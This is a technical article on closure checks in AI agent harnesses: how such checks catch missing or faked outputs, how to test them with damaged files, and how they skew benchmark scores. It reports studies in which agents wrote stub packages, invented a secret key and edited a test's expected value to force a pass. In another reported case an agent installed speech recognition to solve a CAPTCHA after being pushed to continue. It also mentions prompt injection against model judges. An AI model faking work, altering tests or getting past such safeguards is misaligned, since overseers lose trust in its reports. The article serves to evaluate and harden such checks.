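The rule also limits the harm from prompt injection, which is text from an agent or input file meant to manipulate the model's verdict. Even if the text persuades the model to approve, the run must still pass the file test. The guarantee reverses if the harness accepts a finish when either judge approves, because a lenient model could then let through a run with a missing file.

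The proof covers one decision about a fixed set of files, not a whole run with retries. If the model rejects a correct `report.md` and the agent replaces it with a wrong one, the model and the file test may both accept the new version. The run then ends with a false pass that would not have happened with the file test alone. A judge that often blocks correct files can therefore lower the quality of the final work, even though it never makes any single decision more lenient.

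Model judges also need testing. Confident wording misled the judges in Advani's study, and an engineer at Anthropic found a different fault in a model that reviewed web applications. In early runs, the model found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that differed from a person's and revised its instructions to correct them. Its verdicts became reasonable after several rounds of revision, but it still missed bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly.

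### Files written only to pass

A refusal pressures the agent to produce something that passes. If the agent can't do the real work, it may write a stub, a stand-in with the right name and form but not the real content. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, measured how often this happens by asking agents to set up software that needed a package they could not obtain, for example because it was on a private company server. The software's tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests, so every pass was a false pass.

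In two existing harnesses, the agents usually faked the package, and the harnesses mostly reported success. In one run on a modified open-source project, the agent needed a secret key it did not have. It invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected value in the test to match. This is a clear case of self-attestation, because the agent supplied both values being compared.

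Matter then built a simpler agent and tried several remedies, with 16 impossible runs for each model.

| Remedy | Faked runs, Qwen3.5-Plus | Faked runs, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A rule against stand-ins, with an instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| The rule, the tool, and an end to the run once the agent reports | 0 | 0 |

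The tool alone had no effect, and neither model used it. With the rule alone, Qwen faked the package in only three of 16 runs, but the other 13 continued to the step limit. Qwen seems to have needed both a clear ban and a clear way to stop, although the difference between 3 and 0 of 16 could be chance. In one of the existing harnesses, the remedy worked only after Matter replaced the original instructions with ones that put less emphasis on passing tests.

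This suggests adding a line to the closure check's refusal message: "Do not create a stand-in for data or software you cannot obtain." The agent can already finish with `success=false` under the earlier message, but Matter's results suggest that this option alone may not be enough.

### Valid results that score badly

A check can be correct about everything it tests and still accept a poor result. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to route nine waveguides, channels that carry light across a chip. The task came with a program, `check_routing.py`, that tested whether the routes connected the right points, avoided obstacles and kept a minimum distance from each other. But the score depended on the total cost of the routes, so a layout could pass every test and still score badly.

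The harness had a completion gate, developed by a model on earlier tasks, that refused a finish after a visible error or if the agent had hardly run anything. With this gate, successes on a task to set up a web server had risen from 1 to 5 out of five runs. In the routing task, the agent produced a valid layout, ran the supplied program, saw it pass and finished. The gate allowed this because neither condition for refusal applied.

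The model that maintained the harness made two changes to address this. The first added a notice that a valid solution may not be a good one. The second rejected one attempt to finish if the output showed a valid solution with a score. Neither change fixed the routing task or the production-planning task, which was also a target. The final version rejects layouts whose own output marks them as invalid and only warns about cost.

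Accepting a valid layout with an uncompetitive score is a false pass if good work requires a competitive score, but not if the layout only has to be valid. The definition of good work should come from the task. If it comes from the check itself, the measured error rate will only show whether the check's code works as written. A closure check could reject a layout that scores worse than a simple baseline, but it usually can't calculate the best possible score.

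*AgentSWE* (2026) has coding agents build other agents. Of 113 runs that passed its validity checks and received a grade, 33 still broke at least one rule that caps the score.

### How to test your own check

The steps below use the orders task, but they apply to any closure check.

1. **Run the check on good outputs.** Use at least one per task, and include different forms that a user would accept, such as a run with no `dropped.csv` because no rows were dropped. Every refusal is a false block.

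2. **Run it on the starting workspace.** A pass here means that the check is vacuous or is accepting files from an earlier run.

3. **Damage copies of the good outputs.** Several of the edits below follow *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), which altered correct runs to look for weak verifiers.

| Edit | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Claim success and write nothing | Refuse |
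| Leave out the last file, `report.md` | Refuse |
| Keep the header of `clean.csv` and delete the rows | Refuse |
| Keep the headings of `report.md` and delete the text | Refuse |
| Change one price in `clean.csv` | Refuse |
| Write the last row of `clean.csv` twice | Refuse |
| Use correct outputs made from a different `orders.csv` | Refuse |
| Add a blank line at the end of `report.md` | Accept |

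4. **Report each kind of damage separately.** *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document editing, did this on 36 tasks. Its verifiers caught all 36 deleted files and all 36 files that no longer opened, but only 33 of 36 faults in a document's internal structure. The overall figure of 97% would have hidden the difference. Include the cases that produced no verdict.

5. **Look at every false pass by hand.** Some edits turn out to be harmless. One that the DocOps verifiers missed had changed only a display setting in a spreadsheet, which had nothing to do with the task. Correct the label for such a case, but never assume that an edit is harmless because the check accepted it.

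6. **Include an impossible task.** Remove an input that the agent needs and see whether it reports failure or invents the data. Any accepted claim of success is a false pass.

7. **Stop changing the check, then test it on new tasks with new kinds of damage.** *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tried out its program for making edits on 100 tasks, froze its verifier, and then audited the verifier on 100 different tasks. The verifier's decision differed from the expected one in 9 of 1,200 cases. If you repair the check after such an audit, you need another new set to measure it again.

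8. **Use enough cases.** If the check makes no errors in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). That is 16% for 20 cases, and it takes 73 cases to get down to 5%. Many edits of the same kind add less information than this suggests, because a check that catches one will probably catch the rest.

9. **Measure the rates on real finishes.** Damaged files show which faults the check can catch, but not how often agents make them. For a trial period, have the harness record the check's verdict without acting on it, and have a person judge a random sample of both accepted and refused finishes. If the two samples cover different shares, weight them accordingly. Suppose the check accepts 880 finishes and refuses 120. A person judges 100 of the accepted ones and finds 35 bad, then judges all the refused ones and finds 90 bad. The estimated number of bad finishes accepted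 is 0.35 × 880 = 308, so the false-pass rate is 308/398, or 77%. Without the weighting, it would appear to be 35/125, or 28%.

10. **Repeat the tests when the tasks or file formats change.** If a new format makes the check too strict, users will probably complain about the false blocks. If the format changes so that the check no longer finds anything to test, it will accept every finish, and only another round of damaged files is likely to reveal it.

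## Using closure checks in a benchmark without distorting its scores

When an agent runs with a closure check, its benchmark score measures the model and the check together. The score no longer shows whether the model notices missing work by itself, and the check can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks each, and an agent sent back for a missing file repairs its work 80% of the time.

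| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct at the first finish | 60 | 64 |
| Correct except for a missing file | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong content | 30 | 34 |
| Score without the check | 60 | 64 |
| Expected score with the check | 68 | 65.6 |

Model B is the better choice if the harness has no closure check, and model A is better if it has one. A reader who sees only one of the two scores could choose the wrong model.

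### Whether a missing file should count against the model

A missing file is often poor evidence of a model's skill at the task. Wang and Huang point out that a task scores zero whether the agent never started it or attempted it and got it wrong. In their comparison of four harnesses, agents in opencode never called a tool in 21 of 72 runs. Another harness, agent-mini, recorded eight runs as completed even though they had lost their connection to the model. People use models inside a harness, so if a product includes a closure check, a benchmark of that product should include it too.

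On the other hand, forgetting a file is a weakness in an agent that works unattended. Such an agent may also have to send an email, update a record or produce something the task implies but doesn't name. A file check covers none of these, and an agent that forgets `report.md` may well forget them too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) found that agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that verifying work unprompted is a useful trait to measure. A closure check does part of this verification for the agent, which makes the trait harder to measure.

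Sending an agent back to work can also reward behaviour users would not want. Li and colleagues describe a web task in which GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. In three harnesses, the agent stopped and asked the user to complete it. Two of them ended the run with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent the agent a generic message to continue. The agent then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and scored 1. A closure check that never lets an agent finish while a file is missing could have the same effect, which is another reason to let agents stop and report failure.

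A check can also conflict with the benchmark's rules. AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. A check that rejects blank output would push them to guess.

### Getting both scores from one set of runs

The simplest way to report scores with and without the check is to run the benchmark twice, but one set of runs can be enough. The check has no effect on the agent until it first blocks the agent from finishing, so the harness can save a copy of the workspace at that point. After the run, the grader scores both the copy and the final workspace. The copy's score is what the run would have scored without the check.

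Suppose the check blocks the agent's first attempt to finish in 40 of 1,000 runs. The grader fails 35 of the saved copies and passes five. The agents then fix 25 of the 35 failing runs and break three of the five passing ones. If the score without the check is 66.0%, the score with it is 68.2%.

This method is also much more precise than using two separate sets of runs. The two scores differ only in the 28 runs whose result changed, so the standard error of the 2.2-point gain is about 0.5 points if the runs are independent. With two separate sets of 1,000 runs, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

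The method has a few conditions:

- The prompt must not mention the check, because an agent that expects one may be less careful.
- The copy has to preserve everything the grader tests. If the grader tests a running server, copying the files is not enough.
- The grader's verdict on the copy must never reach the agent.
- The check must act only at the finish signal. If it also interrupts the agent when the budget runs low, the copy shows unfinished work that the agent might have completed anyway.

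The gain still includes any benefit from the extra work alone, which only the control with uninformative messages described earlier can separate out.

### How much the harness affects scores

Changing the harness can change a score by more than the usual gap between leading models. In an earlier version of Harness-Bench, Yao and colleagues paired six harnesses with eight models on 106 tasks. They also ran OpenAI's Codex on each task, for 5,194 runs in total. Averaged over the eight models, scores ranged from 52.4 out of 100 with the OpenClaw harness to 76.2 with NanoBot. These scores include a model judge's rating of how the agent worked. On task completion alone, the range was 60.0 to 81.6.

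Stronger models varied less from one harness to another, so a closure check may make the gap between models look smaller.

Yao and colleagues found that in 11.1% of failed runs, the agent reasoned plausibly but did not produce the required output. That is about twice the earlier estimate for missing files, although this category may cover more than missing files. In 36.4% of failed runs, the output broke the required format or was incomplete, with problems such as malformed JSON or missing rows. A check that tests structure could therefore affect a benchmark score much more than one that only looks for missing files.

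Model rankings can also depend on the harness. Li and colleagues tested five models on the same 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in four harnesses. The table shows how many tasks two of the models solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Claude leads by 7.9 percentage points in OpenHands and trails by 30.2 in PI. Only one run per task counts, and Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands has a standard error of about 5.6 tasks, so it could be due to chance. The 24-task shift between OpenHands and PI is about three times its standard error, so the harness almost certainly affects this comparison.

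Neither study isolates the effect of a closure check, because the harnesses differ in many other ways, including how quickly the agent works. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, reports that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. A harness that extends the time limit after a refusal could gain points from the extra time alone. In a benchmark, the check and any repairs have to fit within the task's normal limits.

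### Fair and leaked lists

A fair list of required files draws only on what the agent can see, namely the task text and the files in the starting workspace. A list copied from the hidden grader or looked up by task ID leaks information about the scoring. Even when the task text names the same files, the grader's list also reveals which outputs the grader ignores. The rubric by Shi and colleagues uses the grader's code to identify missing outputs, but only to analyse runs that have already ended.

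Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* defines cheating to include giving an agent task-specific information, and the benchmark's maintainers remove submissions that do this. A lookup table of expected files would clearly break the rule. The update also lists altered time limits as cheating, so a developer who extends the limit for repairs risks having the submission removed.

Leaks can happen by accident. QuantFlow uploaded the `tests/` folder from each Terminal-Bench task along with its agent, Pilot. The company said this was left over from its own testing code. The maintainers removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit. In that setup, a closure check that takes file names from any tests in the workspace would have read the grader's tests, even if its developer had meant it to use only visible ones.

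Even a benchmark's official code can contain a leak. An agent in the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had sample tasks that included real benchmark examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for runs with the agent, when they had a model analyse the logs, and they excluded the agent from their results.

### Why a leak does not carry over to new tasks

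Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 benchmark tasks without a check. In two of the failed tasks, it forgets a file that the task names. In another eight, the task doesn't name the output path, and the agent saves correct work where the grader doesn't look. The second column shows the score on another 100 tasks of the same kind.

| Source of the required list | Benchmark tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
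| No check | 60 | 60 |
| Task text | 62 | 62 |
| Table of expected files by task ID | 70 | 60 |

The table of expected files adds ten points on the benchmark because it gives the agent the file paths that the grader checks. It adds nothing on the new tasks because it has no entries for them, and it would add nothing on a user's own tasks for the same reason.

Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark does not reveal every leak. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts tied to one task from shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. If most of a benchmark's graders read `/app/result.json`, a check that always requires this file would also raise scores on unseen tasks from that benchmark. On a benchmark that doesn't use this file, the check would block agents from finishing even when their work was correct.

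Two edits to a task can expose both kinds of leak, and neither needs an agent run:

1. Change the task's ID and build the required list again. The list should stay the same.
2. Change an output path in the task text, for example from `/out/clean.csv` to `/results/orders.csv`. The list should change with it.

A lookup by task ID fails at least one of these tests, and a rule that always requires `/app/result.json` fails the second.

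A developer can also fit a check to a benchmark without any lookup, by reading failed runs and adding a rule for each one. The best evidence comes from harnesses that a model rewrites. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to revise a harness and ten to choose the best version. On 34 other tasks, pass rates changed by −1.4 to +1.2 points, although the same method had produced clear gains on the tasks it was tuned on. *TransHarness* (2026) found that changes that raise scores on the original tasks can lower them on a new benchmark.

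*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) shows how to divide such a gain into overfitting to the benchmark, the effect of extra computation, and a remainder, which is an upper limit on the improvement that might generalise. A closure check can produce all three, since it also gives the agent more steps.

The final test should therefore include at least one benchmark that was not used in designing the check. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) uses five unseen benchmarks for this purpose.

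A smaller gain on another benchmark does not by itself prove a leak. With the same 4B model, Mingbird led opencode by 0.41 on tasks that Wang and Huang wrote, but by 0.119 on tau2-bench. Both harnesses scored close to perfect on one part of tau2-bench, and without that part the lead was 0.195. In addition, tau2-bench scores changes to a database, so checks on output files help less.

### What benchmark papers disclose

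Published papers often leave out details needed to judge the effect of a closure check. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not tell which score to cite.

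They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to five fields.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
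| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money used to run the models, and none fully specified its harness. By Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, the average for agent benchmarks would fall to 0.36 without the extra harness field, although they suggest that the field lowers the average.

The audit is a pilot scored by one person. It covers papers that introduce benchmarks, and later papers that report results on those benchmarks may disclose more. The harness field is also scored strictly, since full marks require an identifier for the exact software environment.

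The harness field is not strict enough for closure checks. It requires a stopping rule, which the researchers define as a limit on steps, tokens or time. A paper could report a limit of 50 steps and earn full marks without mentioning that its harness can block an agent from finishing. If the harness is public, readers could find the check in the code, but few will look.

### What to report

The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 runs, with an assumed average cost of $0.70 per run without the check and an additional $0.30 for each refusal.

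| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Score without the check | 66.0% |
| Score with the check | 68.2% |
| Runs with a refused finish | 40 of 1,000 |
| Outcomes after refusal | 25 fixed, 3 spoiled, 12 unchanged |
| False blocks | Up to 5 of 660 good finishes (0.8%) |
| Added cost | $12 in total, or 1.7% |
| Source of the required list | Task text only, read by a pattern and a model |

The number of times a closure check refuses to let an agent finish means little without the task outcomes. In runs by Li and colleagues, openJiuwen prompted Kimi K3 to recheck its work on 54 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but the prompt did not decide the result in any of the matched pairs of runs they read.

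At most five blocks were false, because the grader may not check every file that the task requires. If the agent had left out a required file that the grader doesn't check, the block was correct even though the grader would have passed the work. A person should compare each of the five cases with the task text.

Another useful figure is the share of runs that end normally and leave something the grader can read, whether or not it is correct. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls this the valid completion rate. Across its 52,168 runs, the harness with the best valid completion rate for a model did not always have the best task scores. A closure check could raise this rate without raising the score, because an agent blocked from finishing can write a file with the wrong content.

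The report should also state the maximum number of refusals, the wording of the refusal message and the time limit. Publishing the list of required files for every task lets others compare it with the task text. The full logs of failed runs are also worth publishing. Terminal-Bench requires logs only for passing runs, which would leave out any run where the agent finished correctly, was wrongly blocked from stopping, and then spoiled its work.

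Models being compared should all run in the same harness with the same check. Shared harnesses are less common than they should be. Kapoor and colleagues examined nine benchmarks, and only two had earlier results from the same harness for at least four of the models on their list.

### How task writers can help

Task writers can prevent most disputes about which files are required by giving the full path of every output in the agent's instructions. In one Harness-Bench task, for example, the agent reads a sales table, a policy document and a Word template, and has to produce `out/summary.json` and `out/report.docx` in its workspace. With both paths in the instructions, the closure check could use a simple pattern to list the required files, and an agent without a closure check would also know where to save its work.

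The text should also state when an optional file becomes required and which files must stay unchanged. The grader should not require any path or column name that the agent cannot know. Li and colleagues similarly recommend giving agents checkable criteria for the deliverables where the task permits. A benchmark could provide these criteria as an output contract, as long as every agent receives the same one.

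Some tasks are deliberately vague about their outputs because working out what to deliver is part of the test. Naming the files would make these tasks easier and stop them from measuring that skill, so the benchmark should use a grader that can find the output wherever the agent saved it.

Adding paths to an existing benchmark changes its tasks, so the maintainers should release the result as a new version. *Benchmarks as Software* found various defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the corrected tasks became version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points while the ranking stayed almost the same. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same agent.
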